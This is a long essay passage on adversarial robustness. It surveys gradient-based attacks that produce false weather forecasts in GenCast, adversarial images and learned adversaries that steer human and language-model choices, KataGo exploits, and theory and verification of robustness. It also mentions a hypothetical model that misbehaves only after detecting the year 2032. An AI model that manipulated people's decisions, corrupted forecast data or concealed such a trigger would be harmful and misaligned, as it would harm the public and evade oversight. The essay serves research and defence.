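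Physics-based models can also supply extremes that the historical record lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding these models' simulations of record-breaking events to the training data. Learned models can generate extremes too. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from a model that generates rainfall, and the model still produced storms beyond the limit of its training data. This is more encouraging than Sun and colleagues' result, but the researchers told the model to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that one is coming.

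In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulate extreme weather by making small changes to real starting conditions. They used gradients from a weather model to find changes that turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that hit the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did. They propose using such storms for training and emergency planning. An attacker can use nearly the same method to produce a false forecast.

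### False forecasts from altered observations

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast by altering the data it starts from. They chose 100 large towns and cities and searched for changes that would make the model predict extreme weather there two days later. As in attacks on image classifiers, they used the model's gradients to guide the search and kept the changes small.

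The attack could raise the noise in the starting data by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the data's normal error. On average, about 0.08% was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. These percentages measure the amount of noise, which the attack spreads across the global grid, although the paper's summary describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

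At the 0.25% limit, the attack raised the forecasts by an average of:

- 30.7 metres per second for wind, averaged over 12 hours
- 24.6°C for temperature
- 221 mm for rain over 12 hours

It could also hide real disasters. In a test on data from 2005, the altered forecast moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans.

Ordinary errors in the starting data are much larger than these changes, yet two-day forecasts are usually good, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) likewise found that targeted changes affected FourCastNet but small random noise barely did, although it did not limit the size of the targeted changes.

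A real attack would be harder than the one Imgrund and colleagues tested. They altered the finished grid, but an attacker would have to alter measurements before a forecasting centre combines them with other data, and keep doing so as new forecasts come out. The attack also requires the model's weights, which is realistic because Google DeepMind released the weights of WeatherNext 2 in August 2026. However, no one appears to have published the same attack on that model.

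A record heatwave can mislead a model because it lies outside the training data, even when nobody is looking for a weakness. The altered observations, by contrast, look like normal weather with normal errors, and they mislead the model because someone chose them for that purpose. Adding more extreme storms to the training data could help with record extremes but gives no clear protection against altered observations. Checking for unusual inputs has the same limitation, since even with perfect knowledge of the normal error, a statistical test would have detected the attack at most 3.1% of the time.

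Physics-based models aren't limited to the range of past records, but altered data may still distort their forecasts. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state can grow in these models too. Imgrund and colleagues' attack targeted only GenCast. Giving the same altered data to a physics-based model would show how much of the effect is specific to learned models.

Imgrund and colleagues consider using a physics-based model to check a learned model whenever it forecasts extreme weather. This could expose a false hurricane forecast, but the check would never run if the learned model's forecast omitted a real hurricane. Running both models every time would cover that case, but when the two disagreed, forecasters would still have to decide which to believe, and the learned model is often right in such cases.

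## Whether people have the same weakness

People also learn from examples, and opponents can provoke their mistakes. Magicians and confidence tricksters have done this for centuries, relying on experience. Computer searches found the attacks on KataGo and image classifiers, and researchers have since tried the same approach on people.

Nobody can compute gradients through a brain or reset it after a failed attempt. Researchers therefore attack a computer model that resembles a person in some respect, then test whether the same attack works on people.

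### Altered pictures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once. They added a filter to each classifier that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a 255-step brightness scale, enough for people to notice but not enough to hide the subject. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

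As a control, the researchers flipped some alterations upside down before adding them to the photograph. A flipped alteration should degrade the picture about as much as an unflipped one, but it almost never fooled the networks. People also made more errors with the unflipped alterations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

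In another test, Elsayed and colleagues had people choose between two wrong labels. People might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the networks' label more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

People with unlimited time to look at the altered images generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that the image-recognition networks lack, which may correct the error given enough time. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to alterations that an attack on such networks doesn't find.

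Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as one of an omelette. One version was altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the "cat" version slightly more often than chance. With changes of only two steps, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to design the changes.

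The 52% is statistically reliable, but it measures a slight preference in people's answers to an unusual question. The same researchers found that people made few errors when they only had to name what a single altered picture showed.

People's ability to guess a classifier's answer is even weaker evidence that they share its vulnerability. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a machine would give, but a person can do this without being fooled. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of the agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

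Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by designing the changes with adversarially trained networks. People saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. When pixel values were typically changed by about 8% of the brightness range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed the changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

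Changes to an image had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as they disrupted a robust network's. Gaziv and colleagues describe their estimates of human vulnerability as lower bounds, because their networks only approximate human vision.

It is less clear that these people were wrong. If most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the changes may have turned it into a picture of a bird, as in some of the invalid test pictures for image classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the answers of unhurried people as correct, but that standard can't reveal the errors unhurried people make. Games and tasks with payoffs can reveal those errors, because the rules determine who has lost.

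### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, attacked people's choices instead of their perception. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a task, froze the network, and trained an adversary against it. They then used the adversary on new people.

In the simplest task, 157 people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice revealed a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when that square was unlikely to be chosen. Real people chose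 the target square 70% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated the task with four language models, training a separate adversary for each:

| Who was choosing | Target chosen without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 50% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

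The last three models tended to keep choosing whichever option had given rewards early on. People switched more often after an unrewarded choice, which made them harder to steer. All four models are old, so the table is better evidence about people than about current systems.

In the second task by Dezfouli and colleagues, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and did not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only rearrange the symbols, and it set the order without seeing anyone's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

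The third task comes closest to exploitability, because people could lose money to the adversary. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. If someone invested 10 units, the adversary received 30, and returning 10 would leave each side with 20. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first to gain people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

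That adversary earned 273 units from people, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Their own adversaries earned 377 from GPT-3.5 but only 205 from Gemini 1.5, which earned 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also earned more than their adversaries, mainly because they invested little. So although people were harder to steer than most of the models in the first task, they were easier to exploit in this one.

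The experiments show that a computer can find ways to influence people without a human expert's help. In *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering". But participants had at most a few dollars at stake and the tasks were very simple, so the results provide little evidence of how well this would work on important decisions.

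### A million games against the same champion

None of these experiments found a strong human player who, like KataGo, loses repeatedly to a strategy that beginners can defeat. One objection is that nobody has been able to search properly for such a strategy. The cyclic adversary played about a million training games against KataGo, which did not learn from them. A human champion playing one game an hour for eight hours a day would need more than 340 years to play as many, and would learn from them. An adversary that could copy a champion's brain and reset it after every game might find a similar strategy.

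The closest real equivalent is opening preparation in chess. In the online discussion that Wu joined, one commenter said anyone due to play the champion Magnus Carlsen should use a computer to search his past games for a flaw in a favourite opening. Another expected Carlsen to have an answer ready. Human champions know that opponents study them and can prepare, whereas a frozen program can't.

Amateurs avoid the cyclic trap with no special training, which is the best reply to the objection that people seem safer only because no one can play a million test games against them. A novice beat the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, and Tseng and colleagues say the attack is consistent enough that people can explain to novices how to defend against it.

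This only partly answers the objection, because the adversary trained against KataGo, not amateurs. The amateurs' wins against the adversary show that they don't share KataGo's blind spot, but they may have others. Amateurs also lose to any strong player, so in the strict sense they are already as exploitable as possible. Nobody can yet run the real test, which is whether a weak strategy could beat a human champion.

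People may have three separate advantages over KataGo: fewer blind spots, the ability to learn from a single loss, and protection from unlimited testing.

### Fewer blind spots

For vision, there is fairly good evidence that people have fewer blind spots than AI systems. Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison of 52% with 85.3% is reasonably fair, because the designers had no direct access to the people or the network they tested. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested people and classifiers on photographs covered by partly transparent geometric patterns. At one pattern strength, even the best models misidentified about 13% of the pictures that people identified correctly.

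Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People see a richer world than a collection of photographs, use vision for much more than naming things, perceive objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections in the brain. Each reason has some support from experiments in which networks with a similar feature became more robust.

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that people have only a modest advantage over adversarially trained networks. Researchers could reduce it further by using better models of human vision to find weaknesses in human vision that current models miss.

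The evidence from Go covers only one blind spot. People judge large rings of stones better than KataGo does, but no one has searched for positions that strong human players consistently misjudge and weak players don't.

### Learning from one loss

In the interview Go Magic published, Wu says that people can often learn from an explanation or a few examples to understand a shape like the two-headed dragon, a group that lives although its eyes look false. KataGo trained on probably about a million rows of data from games with loops and still lost to new versions of the cyclic attack.

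Wu was describing experience with Go players, not an experiment, but the difference is so large that careful measurement would be unlikely to reverse it. Shin Jin-seo's recovery after losing the first game against KataGo is another example.

Learning helps only if people can tell what went wrong. When a Go player loses a ring of stones, the stones leave the board, and a teacher can point to the move that would have saved them. In Dezfouli and colleagues' first task, people saw only whether the square they chose gave a reward. The adversary used what they learned from each choice to steer them.

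George, Iyer and colleagues studied this weakness in *Attractor Inversion* by fitting very small networks to people's choices. In the two-option task, adversaries changed how the networks responded to unrewarded choices but had no clear effect on their response to rewarded ones. How a person normally made choices also helped predict how far an adversary could shift them (r = −0.60), so some people may be much easier to steer than others.

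### Protection from unlimited testing

Dezfouli and colleagues considered training their adversary directly on people, but judged it unfeasible because people respond slowly and the adversary needed too many examples. This gives people only limited protection, because records of 484 people playing the first task normally were enough to build a substitute that the adversary could test as often as needed. The adversary got the substitute to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and its success rate was only about six percentage points lower with real people.

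The same method would be harder to use in Go. Researchers could train a network to imitate a champion and then train an adversary against the imitation. But a network that learned from human games misjudged rings too, so the adversary might exploit weaknesses that the imitation has but the champion doesn't.

Differences between people also offer some protection. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used pictures that were ambiguous to networks, and different people saw different things in them. An attack that works on one person may therefore fail on another, whereas every copy of a network has the same weaknesses.

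### Systems whose weights do not change

Most deployed networks keep the same weights until their developer releases a new version, so an attacker who finds a reliable trick can reuse it in later games and against every copy. Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 online games against one KataGo-based program. A human professional who kept losing large rings of stones that way would surely have become suspicious well before the fifteenth game.

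Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a system while people are attacking it, or that keep a record of earlier inputs. For example, a company that runs an image classifier could look for long series of nearly identical pictures, which are common when an attacker is searching for an error. This gives a system some of the protection people have from unlimited testing, but only if attackers have to use the company's copy. It wouldn't protect KataGo, which anyone can download and test in private.

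Updating the weights would not give KataGo a person's ability to learn from one loss. Adapting to one known adversary took KataGo about 14 GPU days in Tseng and colleagues' experiment. A program that updated its weights this way could stop a particular attack within days if it had enough computers, but it would probably still lose to the next variant. Tseng and colleagues did not test such a program.

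Learning during use also gives attackers a chance to influence what a program learns. If it trains on games against the public, an opponent could play bad games on purpose to teach it the wrong lesson, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary chose which rewards people would see. Developers could check each update before releasing it, but this would give attackers more time to use a trick that already works.

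The operator of a language model has the quicker option of adding a written warning to its instructions without changing the weights. This is the closest equivalent to explaining the two-headed dragon to a beginner. The model still has to identify when the warning applies, and language models often fail to detect their own errors unless prompted.

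## Whether every learned system must be exploitable

Go programs, image classifiers, language models and weather models all have weaknesses that their usual results do not reveal, and people have some too. Four general arguments suggest that any system that learns from examples will be exploitable:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the average | Training lowers the average loss. Rare failures add almost nothing to it. | Rare failures persist. |
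| Hard learning | A robust classifier may exist. Finding it may take more computation than anyone has. | Practical training produces fragile classifiers. |
| Imperfect play | No feasible computation finds perfect play in a game like Go. Programs use only feasible computation. | Every Go program has flaws. |
| Uneven contest | A defender has to cover every case. An attacker needs only one. | The attacker wins in the end. |

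### Training for the average

A failure that occurs once in ten million inputs barely affects the average loss. But as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-ten-million failure would occur about 100 times.

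The argument explains why rare failures often remain after training but doesn't prove that they must. A system that learns the exact rule has no rare failures and the lowest possible average loss. The simpler network in the spheres task learned the exact rule when trained on unlimited data.

Developers can also make the worst case part of the objective, as adversarial training does for images and regret minimisation does for poker. However, good worst-case performance on the training examples does not guarantee it on new ones. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) cites an earlier proof that an idealised form of adversarial training can fail in this way. The learner can correctly classify every allowed variation of its training examples and still fail on new examples that another classifier would handle perfectly.

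Hanneke and Shaeiri's remedy is to train classifiers on random selections that each keep about half of the examples, then have the classifiers vote. Each classifier correctly labels every allowed altered version of the examples it was trained on, so it can make errors on 20 particular examples only if its selection left out all 20, which happens about once in a million selections. When the learner chooses from a limited variety of classifiers, such errors are too rare to receive many votes.

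With this method, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can take more data still stands, because it concerns a task that is unusually easy without an adversary, while the new theorem compares the hardest tasks of each kind. The theorem assumes that the learner can find a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on the training examples when they are attacked, however much computation that takes.

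### A robust classifier that no one can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations for adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. To show that computation could be the obstacle, they constructed a task that is easy to learn but very hard to learn robustly.

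*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a second version, in which the task is to distinguish a pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings. Such a generator stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that no feasible test can distinguish from a truly random string.

Suppose the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000. It has at most 2^500 outputs, out of 2^1,000 possible strings. Fewer than one in a billion random strings differ from some output in 100 or fewer places. A classifier that labels a string as generated when it differs from some output in at most 50 places would therefore stay correct even if an adversary flipped 50 bits.

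Checking 2^500 outputs one by one is impossible, so the construction uses a generator whose secret key is the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can classify the strings quickly. A learner has only the examples, and learning to classify the strings from them would break a standard assumption in cryptography.

At this point the task is infeasible even without an adversary. The last step is to append a number to each input that reveals the label, such as 0 for random strings and a small value ρ for the generator's outputs. A learner can then be right every time by reading that number. But an adversary who can change the number by ρ can remove this information, which leaves the learner with the original infeasible task.

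The original version by Bubeck and colleagues uses the same added clue. Apart from that clue, the two clouds of points differ only in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space, and otherwise look like the same normal distribution. A learner that relies on averages over the data, as standard neural network training does, would need exponentially many averages to find those directions.

These results prove that an efficient learner can be accurate on average but fail under attack, even though a robust classifier exists. They don't show that photographs pose this problem. The fragile textures in photographs resemble the added clue, but the rest of a photograph is not encrypted, since people can recognize what it shows. Bubeck and colleagues call natural data the most important open question for their thesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,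 makes the general point that such hardness results do not replace the study of natural data.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) proves that robust learning is almost as fast as ordinary learning when inputs follow a normal distribution in d dimensions. The paper compares its learner with the best classifier among those that have, for every r, at most a share K · r of inputs within distance r of their boundary.

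Their method fits a polynomial to the data. Finding the exact worst change to each input would be infeasible, so they give the polynomial an extra input, *a*, that stands for distance. They penalise the polynomial wherever its value changes faster with the original input than with *a*. The values at *a* = *r* and *a* = −*r* are then approximate upper and lower limits on what an adversary can achieve within distance *r*.

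The running time is roughly d^(K²/ε²), where ε is the extra error the user will accept. If K is 1 and ε is 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so the method is far too slow to use even for a small photograph with 3,072 values. The theorem still shows that robustness does not always make learning much harder.

Computational hardness is also a poor explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings, because ordinary code can count liberties and amateurs can learn to judge rings. Hardness can even protect a system. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which many inputs are close to one the classifier gets wrong, but an attacker with limited computing power can rarely find such an error. The classifier is fragile in theory but would be safe from realistic attackers.

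### Perfect play is out of reach

Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play in Go is intractable. The proofs that Go is hard concern boards that grow without limit, but the 19-by-19 board is finite, and no one has proved that a program of practical size could not play perfectly on it. The argument is still convincing as a prediction, since KataGo gets even some endgame puzzles wrong.

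But the conclusion that every program has flaws is weak, because it applies both to a program that loses to a plan a beginner can learn and to one that loses only to an opponent trained with a million times as much computation.

People disagreed about whether the cyclic attack had to take so much effort to find. One participant in an online discussion guessed that confusion about circular groups would be among the first 1,000 ideas a group of people might list. If 100 good players each tested one idea a week, they would finish the list in ten weeks. Another participant replied that players had used strong Go programs for years without finding the weakness, and that automated searches often find software bugs that human reviewers have missed for decades. The evidence supports the second view, though no one seems to have organised the kind of search the first participant described.

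### One gap is enough

If a system has 100 independent weaknesses and its developers have a 99% chance of finding each one, there is a 63% chance that they miss at least one. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an example that is worse for the defender, in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Doubling the search time then reveals only one more failure, and an attacker with 1,000 times the defender's computation can find about ten that the defender missed.

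Methods that find attacks with less compute can also help defenders, who can use them before they release a system. Suppose a system has 200 kinds of weakness and each takes 500 GPU days to find. A defender needs 100,000 GPU days to find them all, while an attacker needs only 500 to find one that remains. If a better method reduces the search to 5 GPU days per weakness, the defender can find all 200 in 1,000 GPU days, leaving none for an attacker to find.

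This works only if the number of weaknesses is limited and each fix removes a whole kind of weakness without creating another. If a fix covers only the exact attack that prompted it, a search that takes less compute only lets the attacker find the next variant sooner. KataGo's defences have been closer to the second case, although Tseng and colleagues think the first may still be possible.

### Games without a trade-off

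Tseng and colleagues also point out that Go has no fundamental conflict between average-case and worst-case performance, because a perfect player wins every winning position against any opponent. An image classifier, by contrast, may lose accuracy when it stops using a fragile but useful feature. The defended KataGo did become weaker in normal games, but since Go itself doesn't force this trade-off, the cause must lie in KataGo's training or network.

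In other zero-sum games, being unexploitable can conflict with doing as well as possible against the usual opponents, if those opponents are weak. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each sign at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but only breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock. A player who always throws paper would win every round against that opponent, but would lose every round to anyone who noticed the pattern and threw scissors.

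### Proving that no attack exists

Researchers use formal verification to try to prove that no input in a stated set can cause a particular error. One simple method is to pass ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y, and an adversary can set x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and y from 0.1 to 0.3. The unit's output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every unit gives a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change can make the network choose a wrong label.

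The ranges can be too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both copy x and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can build up until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

Christiano has described verification as giving the adversary extra, imaginary moves. In the example, the adversary can set the two copies of x to different values. Allowing these moves makes the proof much shorter than a list of every possible input, but the proof succeeds only if the network withstands this stronger adversary.

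Verification has so far worked best on small networks. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, defences with proofs have historically been hard to scale to large enough networks and to datasets like ImageNet. Lange and colleagues write that robustness to small changes "remains far from reach" for large modern systems, and that the theory needed to prove it is even further behind.

A proof also covers only the property someone has written down. It is easy to state that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value should alter a label, but no one has an exact definition of a harmless answer from a language model. It is also easy to state that a Go program should never lose a won game, but a proof would have to cover every line of play.

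### What researchers expect

Before the attack on KataGo, about half the people who advised Adam Gleave thought finding a serious weakness was extremely unlikely, while the rest thought weaknesses so obviously existed that there was no point in demonstrating one. Gleave expected a weakness but did not know how hard it would be to find. Afterward, he thought scale improves robustness less than he had believed.

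Gleave and his colleagues think that greater capability alone will not make AI systems robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, describes all machine learning systems of the time as vulnerable to attack. Neither claim implies that robustness is impossible. Tseng and colleagues, who include Gleave, think that robust Go programs may be possible but will probably need significant design changes.

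David Wu's narrower explanation of the cyclic weakness is that large loops are rare in training and vary in too many ways. If it is right, a network that applied what it learned about ordinary groups to loops could avoid much of the problem, so the weakness would not be inevitable in learned systems.

Others expect such flaws to disappear as systems improve. One commenter called the KataGo attack a curiosity that new training would almost certainly fix. Another made a rough guess, based on the law of robustness, that programs like KataGo, with about 0.1 billion parameters, might be 1,000 times too small to avoid most of their weaknesses. That law sets only a minimum size.

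Prompt injections now rarely work on the best language models, which is some evidence for this optimism. But developers trained and screened those models specifically against such attacks, so the improvement fits Gleave's view at least as well.

Christiano wrote in 2018 that the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons aligning AI might prove impossible with current methods. Christiano still saw three plausible approaches: adversarial training, verification and studying how a network works inside. But Christiano worried mainly about capable systems actively working against people. KataGo's errors with rings are ordinary mistakes, so these approaches could prevent the failures that most worried Christiano and still leave Go programs exploitable.

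ARC has since worked on estimating how often a model fails without having to find a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) propose this as an alternative to adversarial training (this is Gabriel Wu, not KataGo's creator). They want to estimate the probability that a model produces a certain output on inputs from a given distribution, even when the output is too rare to appear in a random sample.

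For example, suppose a harmful output requires two conditions inside the network, each of which occurs on one input in 30,000. Random tests can measure how often each condition occurs. If the two are independent, they occur together on about one input in 900 million, but if they tend to occur together, the true rate is far higher.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then would never reveal the problem, but examining the model's internal workings might. Experiments so far have used language models with only one to four layers, and one online critic thinks good estimates of such low probabilities may be impossible. Even a correct estimate would apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs, and an adversary can use inputs outside it.

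In *returning to arc*, Christiano calls ARC's broader plan to explain how networks produce their behaviour "an ambitious bet". According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

### Attack cost as the measure

A more useful question than whether a system has any weakness is whether the cost of finding one rises faster than the cost of defence. In the formula that Howe and colleagues' results roughly follow, the attack cost grows in proportion to D^s, where D is the defence cost, so the defender gains ground only when s is greater than 1. Suppose that a defence costing 1,000 GPU days can be beaten for 100:

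| s | Attack cost when D = 1,000 | When D = 10,000 | When D = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 3,162 | 100,000 |

If s is 0.5, the attacker's compute falls from 10% of the defender's to 1%, and if s is 1.5, it rises from 10% to 100%. Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers had an s below 1 at every model size. Researchers trained the Go adversaries in too many different ways for anyone to fit a reliable curve.

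Tseng and colleagues define two kinds of robustness. A program has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation. It has high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by computing more during play. The gift attack is much less of a problem than the cyclic attack by the second standard, because it fails once KataGo searches a little further.

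The effort measured for any attack is only an upper limit on the effort needed, because someone may find an easier method. As with KataGo, a fair test needs new attacks, including ones adapted from old adversaries. The effort needed to repeat an attack also matters. Even a very long search can be worthwhile if thousands of people can then use the result without repeating the search, as they can with the cyclic attack.

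A system could pass this test and still be exploitable in theory. For example, an attacker with unlimited computation could break most modern encryption by trying every key. But adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. No published defence for a large neural network has come close to adding so much work for the attacker with so little for the defender.
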